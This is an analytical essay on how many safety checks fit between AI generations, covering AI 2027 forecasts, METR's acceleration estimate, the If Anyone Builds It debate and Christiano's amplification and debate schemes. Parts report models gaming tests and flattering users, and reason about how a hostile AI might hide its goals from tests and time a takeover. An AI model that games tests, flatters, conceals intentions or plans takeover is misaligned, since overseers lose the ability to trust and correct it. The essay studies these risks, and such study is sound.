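| Four-month doublings | 28 months | 14 | 1.4 times | 2 months |
| Twice as fast | 14 months | 7 | 2 times | 1 month |
| Five times as fast | 5.6 months | 2 | 5.7 times | 12 days |
| Ten times as fast | 2.8 months | 1 | 32 times | 6 days |

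At ten times the speed, a company that keeps its old release schedule gets one check, on a model that can handle tasks 32 times as long as its predecessor could, so the small-steps condition fails. If the company releases models ten times as often, the steps stay small, but the judges have six days for each. The company can avoid both problems only by delaying further progress until each check is done. For example, if a proper check takes four weeks and may cover no more than one doubling, ability can't double more often than every four weeks, even if the researchers could go faster.

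The table assumes a steady speed. If progress accelerates, most of the checks come early, when they matter least. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 16 months. With a release every two months, the first three doublings get four or five checks and the last three get two.

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more computing power) by a factor of 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Fitting a smooth curve to those numbers gives about seven years of ordinary human progress between Agent-3 and Agent-4. If ordinary progress halves the computing power needed for a given ability every year, as in one of *AI 2027*'s examples, seven years multiply efficiency by 128. This is about eighteen of Christiano's 30% steps, and OpenBrain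 approves them all at once. Christiano's method of combining changes into larger packages works only as long as someone keeps the packages small.

AI 2027 treats the speed of progress as uncertain, and the number of possible checks depends heavily on that speed. In the scenario, getting from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes nine months, enough for four two-month checks. If progress were five times slower, it would take nearly four years, enough for 22 checks. If progress were five times faster, superintelligence would arrive in less than two months, before the judges had finished the first check.

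### How the forecast has changed

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. On a standard test of software repair, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The time horizon for coding was almost exactly on the scenario's central path, but well below a graph originally published with an error.

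At 65% of the pace, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Two years is enough for twelve two-month checks, which gives human judges a much better chance than the original scenario did. The authors had also imagined OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. This is less encouraging, because a company with such a small lead loses it by spending two months on a check that its rivals skip.

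During 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the original dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly, using a method that relies less on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

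A much larger revision followed in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

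Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

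This is a lot to build on one report about one company. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show other developers how to go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

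The doubling is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the forecasts that depend on it are even less certain. In less than a year, the same small group of forecasters pushed its dates back, brought them forward by more than a year, and then brought them forward again. A planner can't use forecasts that change this much to work out whether there will be four more checks or twenty.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

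If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, a fixed release interval would allow half as many checks over the same amount of progress. If the pace kept rising, the number would fall much further. Which happens depends on how AI's contribution to research turns into better AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the report, works backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's ability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its normal rate, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the speed of improvement is proportional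 to the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply labour by between four and nine to make methods improve two to three times as fast.

That is only the requirement at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers then need still more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls. The agreement is suggestive, though people are poor judges of their own productivity and the assumption of equal importance is made for convenience.

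If an AI company's labour has effectively grown tenfold, its human judges will struggle to keep up unless their own work has sped up by a similar amount. They can use AI tools to run and summarise tests, but they still have to read the results, argue about them and decide. *AI 2027* assumes that research has similar bottlenecks. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, yet they only quadruple the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power and coding is only one part of research.

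Similar reasoning shows when AI research would become self-sustaining without additional chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion or software-only singularity. Suppose that each time cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose too that AIs do all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort they provide. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it reaches some limit. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows, and progress slows. A shortage of computing power for experiments lowers r, as does any part of the work that AIs can't do.

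Lifland and colleagues include among their methods a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that has studied this feedback loop in detail. The model gives superintelligence in about a year if the loop sustains itself. Whether it does matters more than the one-year estimate, and measuring a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't settle that question, since AI could have doubled the pace once and then run out of easy ideas. Even so, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

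Even a self-sustaining loop of AI progress would eventually end. *AI 2027* describes a case in which the cost of a given ability halves every year under human research, and AI then makes progress a hundred times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but diminishing returns and physical limits would stop this after five to ten halvings. All the remaining progress would take 18 to 37 days, less time than a single two-month check.

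### The current pace of new models

Frontier companies have not come close to that speed, and so far they have kept their steps small by producing models more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months and twelve days after Opus 4.5, as a reader noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading. According to the grading, releases have become more frequent, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably successive versions of one underlying model. Public releases don't include every new model, though. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, about one every five or six weeks.

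Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress has been steady apart from one jump. That argument no longer holds once internal models are included. As in the scenario, the generations that do most to speed up research are used inside the company first, so a check just before public release would come too late for them.

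If the doubled pace means that task lengths in the earlier illustration now double every two months, a new model every five or six weeks can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the one before. Steps of that size are close to those in the first row of the table. So far, the acceleration has reduced the judges' time for each model more than it has enlarged the steps. They once had two months or more per model, and to examine every one they would now have to finish in about half that time.

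Lifland and colleagues' methods give a range of dates for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. The counting rule converts each date into a number of remaining checks, counted from their post of 10 November 2026.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher | Checks at two months each | Checks at five to six weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 1 | 2 |
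| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July 2027 | 4 | 6 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 | 6 | 10 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | 9 | 15 |

The February date moves later when the forecasters also require the model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. They don't treat any one row as their overall forecast. Every row assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. A company that decided two checks were too few could get more by delaying its next model, but it would lose whatever lead it has.

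## Whether checks on weaker systems cover the first one that could overpower its checkers

The counts so far treat every check as equally informative, so a company with fifteen checks left looks much safer than one with two. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reject this because they think nearly all checks will test systems too weak to take control, while the outcome depends on the first system strong enough to do it. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments on both sides, quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of mental work) with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

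### Before and After

The book uses "Before" for the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and can't resist attempts to change its goals. "After" begins once an AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Builders have to align the AI (give it goals that are safe for people) Before, and the alignment then has to hold After. They can learn from a failure Before, but a failure After leaves nobody to learn from it. In terms of the reply's four conditions, the judges lose their power to stop the AI at the same step where their evidence about it becomes least reliable.

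*A Closer Look at Before and After* (2025), one of the book's online supplements, compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good conduct would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before giving them his power.

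Researchers could fool a weak AI into believing that it could take over and see what it does, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests an AI gullible enough to be fooled. An AI that has been told it has a weapon is in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could also try to read the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would need a theory of how AI minds work, and nobody could test that theory in the conditions that matter. If AIs design their own successors, the theory must also cover how minds change from one generation to the next.

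Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory can have an excellent record and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, with few hints of error, such as a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Anyone who had relied on it to send a spacecraft to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

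In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but thinks the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. The book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and doesn't defend it. Without such a jump, she argues, today's AIs have enough in common with later ones for people to learn from their mistakes. She notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and that they have spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

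Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Harms welcomes slow progress because it gives people more practice on related and probably easier problems, but it doesn't give them a second attempt at the hard one. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable takes over, and there is no explosive self-improvement until people have lost control. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another of the online supplements, says this choice was meant to show that an AI not far beyond human ability could be dangerous enough.

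In the comments on Harms's post, Collier agreed that her wording had been too extreme, but she still thought the book needed a radical discontinuity. As she reads the story, Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. She argued that if Sable is only a stronger version of existing models, what people learned from containing those models should help them contain it. Another commenter disagreed and thought that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same ideas but weren't clever enough to act on them.

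Harms is right that a first critical try can exist at any speed of progress, since it only takes an AI that can win and that nobody can correct afterwards. But Collier is right that the speed affects how different that AI is from the last one people could safely study, and the book's near-certainty of disaster depends on that difference being large. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he has some sympathy with the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone, but says the book often leaves out "with today's techniques". Techniques will presumably change before superintelligence is built, and gradual progress would leave more time for them to change.

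Yudkowsky gave his shortest answer to the gradualists in the discussion of a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." A quantity that changes smoothly can also have abrupt effects. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but spreads if each infects 1.1. The improvement that makes an AI able to overpower its checkers might also be small. The reply's first condition, small steps, limits how much an AI's abilities change between checks but not how much its opportunities change.

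### Learning from failures in weaker systems

In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that builders must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks researchers can deliberately produce the relevant kinds of failure in weaker models, measure them and test which remedies work, with help from AI assistants that improve along the way. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that using one model to align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6, is more likely to work if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

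In *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that MIRI considers present research insufficient rather than irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill responded by asking how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that such work will fall short. He said their book would then have to show that everything together is insufficient, including help from AIs of roughly human ability and any extra time people gain by containing or bargaining with untrustworthy AIs. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours doing many things that each help a little, including slowing the period of fastest progress.

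MacAskill's optimism rests partly on a forecast of that period. Once AI fully automates AI research, he expects one year to bring three to five years of progress at 2025 rates, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger accelerations. Six two-month checks would fit in that year, so each would cover a moderate step of six to ten months of progress at 2025 rates. But moderate steps don't show whether the sixth system will behave like the fifth if only the sixth could overpower its checkers.

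In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Barak argues that there is a wide range of AI helpers between those too weak to be much use and those too clever to trust, which he says are the only two kinds the book considers. He also thinks AIs will pass human level at different times in different skills, so he doesn't expect a clear Before and After. In hacking, for instance, an AI might match a leading expert, later a leading team, and later still the best that any government could do in 2025. Defenders would be using AI too, so attackers would need greater ability to succeed. Collier similarly argues that no particular level of intelligence guarantees that an AI can take over the world, since that depends on slow physical work, such as biological experiments, and on how people and other AIs respond.

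This is a good reason to expect the critical step to come later than a simple comparison with human ability suggests, but a weaker reason to think it never comes. Barak accepts that if AIs were running much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to human extinction. He expects many smaller failures first, growing in size. If people ignored them all, he would say they had missed many chances, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think there is only one.

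### Which failures a weak system would show

Weak systems give useful warnings of only some failures. Some bad behaviour benefits an AI at any level of ability. A coding model that can't solve a problem can alter the test so that its program appears to pass, and a commenter on Harms's post says that recent Claude models and OpenAI's o3 have done this. Users may give better ratings to a chatbot that flatters them. Judges can count such failures in each generation and check whether a remedy still works on the next.

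The record on these failures is mixed. In 2023 Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona, became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist. Collier points out that such open hostility had become extremely rare by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Harms counters that models still encouraged users' delusions and quietly disabled software tests. Together, these observations suggest that companies are better at removing obviously bad behaviour than bad behaviour that looks helpful.

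Other failures benefit an AI only if nobody notices them. A weak model might try to mislead its judges and get caught, and a more skilled one might succeed. Judges would then see these failures for a few generations and stop seeing them later, and they couldn't tell from this alone whether the problem had been solved or the models had become better at deception.

An attempt to take control benefits an AI only if it succeeds, so a weak AI that would seize power given a real chance has no reason to reveal that. A weak AI may not even have such a goal yet. Harms suggests that AIs might avoid thinking about takeover while doing so is useless to them, so that the first dangerous system would also be the first to plan seriously for it. In that case, the judges could understand generation n perfectly, including its hidden thoughts, and still be wrong about generation n+1.

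Even alignment that carries over perfectly to a stronger AI might not be enough. Suppose a weak AI's goals differ slightly from what people want. It does mostly useful work because cooperating with people is its best option. A much stronger AI with the same goals might achieve them better by getting rid of people and using the resources for something else. The check would have been correct about the AI's goals, but an error that was tolerable in the weak system would be fatal in the strong one. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is 95% of the way to safety.

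### How much a clean record proves

Barak finds it hard to believe that an AI could hide its intentions perfectly. In his version of the Bob story, a series of Bobs works its way up from intern to manager, and perhaps to mayor and provincial governor. Every Bob would have to hide its real goals without a single mistake, even though it makes mistakes at everything else.

Suppose the judges think there is a 10% chance that a new AI would turn on them if it could win, and that an AI with no such intention always passes their tests. If a hostile AI gives itself away in one test out of 1,000 on average, the judges' estimate falls to about 4% after 1,000 clean tests, and to less than 0.1% after 5,000. If a hostile AI never gives itself away, the estimate stays at 10% however many tests they run. Testing can therefore provide very strong evidence or none, depending on how often a hostile AI gives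 itself away, which the judges don't know.

Training can also lower the rate at which a hostile AI makes mistakes in tests without changing its intentions. Barak and his colleagues found some tendency towards covert behaviour in existing models and tried to train it away. In the same discussion, one of his co-authors warned that as models get better at recognising tests, and companies train against whatever misbehaviour they observe, the observed rate will fall to zero and look like progress. If training reduced the hostile AI's mistakes to one in 100,000 tests, then 1,000 clean tests would lower the judges' estimate of the chance that it is hostile only from 10% to 9.9%. Barak accepts that present alignment methods won't be enough for much stronger systems, but he thinks people would notice them failing.

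Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, described a case in which checks on weaker systems might not be enough. Suppose every hostile AI above ability level X can reliably hide its hostility, while takeover only becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could study hostile AIs only below X, but their remedies would have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they caught might also differ in important ways from the ones they missed. Greenblatt calls this scenario relatively pessimistic and thinks people will probably be able to study hidden hostility in advance. But he thinks they could easily do it badly, particularly if AI companies are in a hurry and have only a few distinct models to examine. Barak agreed that this is one of the hardest things to study and said research might show the problem getting worse.

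### When a hostile AI would act

A hostile AI that cares only about its goals prevailing will try to take over when p, the chance that an attempt now would succeed, is greater than w, the chance that its goals will eventually prevail if it waits.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a model that has different goals has a low w. It might try to take over with a 10% chance of success, and would probably fail where its judges could see it. If it expects its successors to share its goals, w is high, and it can wait for one of them to act. Barak doubts that one generation would identify with a much later one in this way. Greenblatt asked whether Barak would change his mind if hostile AIs were perfectly allied, so that each was happy for a later one to take over.

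The judges' chance of a warning therefore depends partly on whether AIs can solve the problem of trusting their own successors. An AI with no good reason to trust its successor has a reason to act early. The difficulty MIRI studied in proof-based agents would then help human judges, but models trained by similar methods might end up with similar goals without needing to prove anything about each other.

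Another commenter on Barak's post gave the example of a company trying to provoke an early attempt. Suppose the AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and it will act at 23%, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days. If the company can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, and the company will get its warning when the real risk of disaster is 18%. The company could then train the AI not to act when it believes it has a 23% chance, without knowing whether that training would hold when the belief was true.

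Barak replied that many copies of an AI would be running, and several companies would have AIs of similar ability, so some would miscalculate and get caught. This argument is stronger for AIs from different companies than for copies of one model, which would tend to make the same calculation and wait together. Kokotajlo agreed that progress would be continuous but didn't expect an AI to seize its company's data centre and then get caught before another one succeeded. He said that if he did expect such incidents, he would think people had several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that strength. Events could help settle this disagreement.

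### Evidence at the step that matters most

Barak and Yudkowsky agree that people can learn from weak systems and that a sufficiently powerful hostile AI could be fatal. They disagree about whether what judges learn from generation n still applies to generation n+1 when only generation n+1 could overpower them. A small difference in ability supports Barak's view, because the two systems will probably have similar habits and weaknesses. But if generation n+1 has a much greater opportunity to overpower its judges, Yudkowsky's view is stronger, because behaviour that depended on having no chance of winning could change even if the system itself had hardly changed.

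Developers have some control over an AI's opportunity to overpower its checkers. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* for controlling both an AI's motivations and its options, so that people can safely use its work. A company that gave generation n+1 no more access than generation n would make the step between them smaller, but would get less work out of the new system.

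Nobody will know in advance which generation is the first dangerous one, however. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* suggests that researchers would probably stop at an obvious threshold if someone made a clear case that crossing it was dangerous, but might take a series of small steps without carefully evaluating each. Judges would have to give every generation the scrutiny that the first dangerous one needs, which would make each check slower and leave time for fewer of them.

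Barak expects AI to cause visible harm in the real world well before a catastrophe, but that also depends on companies releasing their models. He says he too would consider the situation in *AI 2027* risky, where the developer has no competition and uses its AI only internally. Anthropic's unreleased models of 2026 had competitors, but people outside the company had little chance to see them fail.

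## Christiano's scheme: a human-led overseer for every generation

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification to help human judges keep up with the models they examine. A person working with many copies of the current model trains and oversees the next one, so the check is part of each generation's training.

### One round of the procedure

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person, H, can't judge the designs well alone, and seeing how they work out would take a decade. So H splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and what might go wrong with it. Copies of the current model answer these, and H weighs the answers and decides. This team is slow, so the developers train a new model to give the team's answer directly, a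 step called distillation. Copies of the new model then serve as better assistants to H in the next round.

If A[n] is generation n, the whole scheme is one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The new model imitates a team that includes several copies of the old one. Its ability should therefore lie between the two:

A[n] < A[n+1] < Amplify(H, A[n])

The second inequality lets the team act as a judge, because it means the team is more capable than the model it examines. Unlike MIRI's agent A1, the old generation never has to judge the new one alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team supplies the answers the model learns from and also examines the model whenever it changes.

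The argument for trusting the result is an induction. Suppose A[n] is trustworthy. H is too, so the team is trustworthy, and it is capable enough to tell whether A[n+1] is behaving well. Training under that team should make A[n+1] trustworthy, and the same reasoning applies to A[n+2]. An AI that is trustworthy in this sense can still make honest mistakes. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what people want it to do.

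The scheme is designed to provide small steps and a judge, two of the reply's four conditions. It starts from a person and a model too weak to be dangerous. It does not secure the power to stop, because a company could always switch to a faster way of training. Christiano took this problem seriously, saying that a method that made AI development even ten times slower would almost certainly fail.

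The induction holds only if, in every round, people can split hard questions into easier ones, the team can see why the new model answers as it does, and the error rate does not grow.

### What the human contributes

In each round, H splits the question and then combines the answers. Suppose every question splits into ten. A[1] learns almost entirely from H, because the untrained A[0] gives useless answers. A[2] learns from H and ten copies of A[1], which together stand for 11 pieces of H's work. A[3] learns from a team that stands for 111 pieces, and A[6] from one that stands for 111,111, of which H personally does one.

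The 2018 experiments reduced H's work further. Christiano and his co-authors trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, and used its predictions to generate the training data. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H for each task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. OpenAI, where they did the work, wrote that if the process succeeds, the result is "a totally automated system".

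H's main contribution is therefore the goal. No outside score defines a good transit system, so the models have to learn what counts as one from how H weighs cost against convenience. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compares his scheme with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which improved by learning to predict the results of its own search through possible moves. He wanted to replace the search with something like thinking for longer, which might make a well-meaning system both smarter and better aligned.

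In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the scheme, and Christiano replied point by point. In one objection, Yudkowsky noted that the rules of Go determine who won, and imagined a Go program that had no access to that standard but whose moves improved somewhat when it thought for longer. Repeatedly training the program to give immediately the answers it would reach after longer thought would improve it only as far as its own opinions could take it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

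The team must also outperform a single copy of the model, or the next model has nothing to learn from it. Christiano and his co-authors say the advantage can be small, and that ten copies working together need only do 10% better than one. But it isn't clear that H will keep adding to it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two. It also reanalyses an earlier study in which people with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Part of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, which helps less as models learn more. These experiments had one person and one model, so they don't rule out gains from many copies working for a long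 time, but the copies would then be producing the gains, and the person's main role would be to keep them working toward the goal.

### Whether hard questions split into easy ones

The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks, including finding the shortest route through a network and following an item through repeated shuffles of a list. To find where an item ends up after 32 shuffles, H splits the question in two, asking where the item is after 16 shuffles and then where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more. The models learned all five tasks nearly as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation.

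That was a good result for the training loop, which could have collapsed because each model learns from a moving target. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so the result tested nothing about people. Christiano and his co-authors say the experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He imagined helpers who each work for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He thought that, however many there were, they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on understanding second derivatives, only by mechanically operating a larger program that none of them understood. Christiano answered that experiments were the way to settle this, and that he expected such teams to manage tasks that seemed to him even harder.

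Yudkowsky next objected that a helper's good intentions cover only what the helper understands, so a team of good people who each handle a fragment could carry out a harmful plan without anyone knowing. He compared this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies, but can't use the conversation to order the food he likes. Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought systems go wrong because of particular pressures, such as a powerful search for whatever scores best, and he hoped to combine harmless parts without introducing such pressures. He accepted that if the team ended up running such a search, the scheme would face the original problem again.

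The dispute therefore depends on whether people can split up difficult thinking without losing sight of its purpose, and later work gives Yudkowsky some support. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several uses of splitting since 2018, including a project that built summaries out of smaller summaries. It also describes an experiment where handing subtasks to helpers worked for factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the pieces preserved the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

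This experiment tested only one way of dividing the work, and a better division might keep the suspicious pattern visible. But a judge of successors would have to detect deception, and splitting the work might not suit that task, because a lie can consist of statements that each look reasonable until someone compares them.

### Seeing why the model gives its answers

Distillation doesn't preserve the team's reasoning, even if that reasoning is easy to follow. Christiano and his co-authors note that the trained model may solve a task in a completely different way from the team it imitates. H could have read every step of the team's work and still have no record of how the trained neural network produces its similar answers.

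Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. He thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would remove this difficulty, because the copy would have only the traits of the original, and he called this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he also thought exact imitation was too demanding. A mind that could imitate a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, so the builders would already have a dangerous system before the scheme began. If the imitation only had to fool a human observer, it could contain anything a human wouldn't notice.

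Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted the team to act as an informed overseer, smarter than the model it examined and with some access to that model's internals, for example through a second network that shared the model's parameters and explained its decisions. Developers would also search for situations in which the model was likely to behave badly. He conceded that he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone showed him that either informed oversight or reliable behaviour was impossible.

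The team may also lose the advantage over the model that makes it a competent judge. A model that only imitates the team will probably remain less capable than the team. But Christiano and his co-authors expected that in many important applications, developers would train the model to maximise a reward based on the team's judgements. Such a model could find answers that the team overrates. Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than its overseers to manipulate them if its training rewarded their approval.

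The starting point raises a similar problem. Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later guessed how Yudkowsky would answer the inductive argument. An aligned system with an IQ of 199 would help greatly in building one with an IQ of 200. But training even the first system, however dim, might require a process powerful enough to give it dangerous goals of its own, and the induction would then fail at its first case.

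Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still urged people to fund Christiano's work. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought that other approaches would face them too, and he didn't think MIRI's research on tiling agents would make them much easier. He seems right about this for systems made by training, because a theorem about which successors an agent may approve is of little use to someone who can't tell what a given successor is trying to do.

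### Keeping errors from growing

If a team depends on ten answers, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error, it fails nearly 10% of the time, and the next model learns from that team. To reduce these failures, Christiano proposed an extra step in 2016 called reliability amplification, in which several copies work on the same question and check one another.

The simplest version is a majority vote. Three copies that each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, produce a wrong majority only if at least two of them fail:

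3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If their errors always coincide, the vote fails 1% of the time. The table shows the cases in between. Its last column assumes that the team needs ten voted answers and that one wrong answer spoils the result.

| Share of failures common to all three copies | Chance that the vote is wrong | Chance that the team's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.3% |
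| One in ten | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Half | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| All | 1% | 9.6% |

The original model failed 1% of the time, so the team is more reliable than the model only if the last column stays below 1%. By this arithmetic, voting no longer achieves this once the copies share about 7% of their failures. Beyond that, each generation would learn from a slightly less reliable team than the one before it did.

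Copies of one model seem likely to share far more than that. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, tried all ten possible three-member juries from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. Three judges as accurate as that one, with independent errors, would have reached about 97%. These juries combined different models, which should share fewer errors than copies of one model.

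Christiano knew that voting wouldn't carry over easily from ordinary computing, where correct machines all produce the same result. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on an answer, a vote can't identify the bad copy. He therefore had three copies discuss the question, propose an action each, and vote for every proposal they found acceptable. This requires the copies to be about equally able, because a much cleverer bad copy could sway the other two. A reader also objected that nearly every copy might get some questions wrong. If each copy gets a question wrong 90% of the time, a vote of three gets it wrong 97% of the time.

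### Debate

Christiano also helped develop debate, a related method that needs far less work from the judge. He proposed it with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If the answer depends on smaller questions, the debaters move to whichever one they disagree about, then to a smaller one inside it. In the earlier illustration, the team that trained A[6] represented 111,111 pieces of work. A debate over the same question would pass through only six of them, one at each level.

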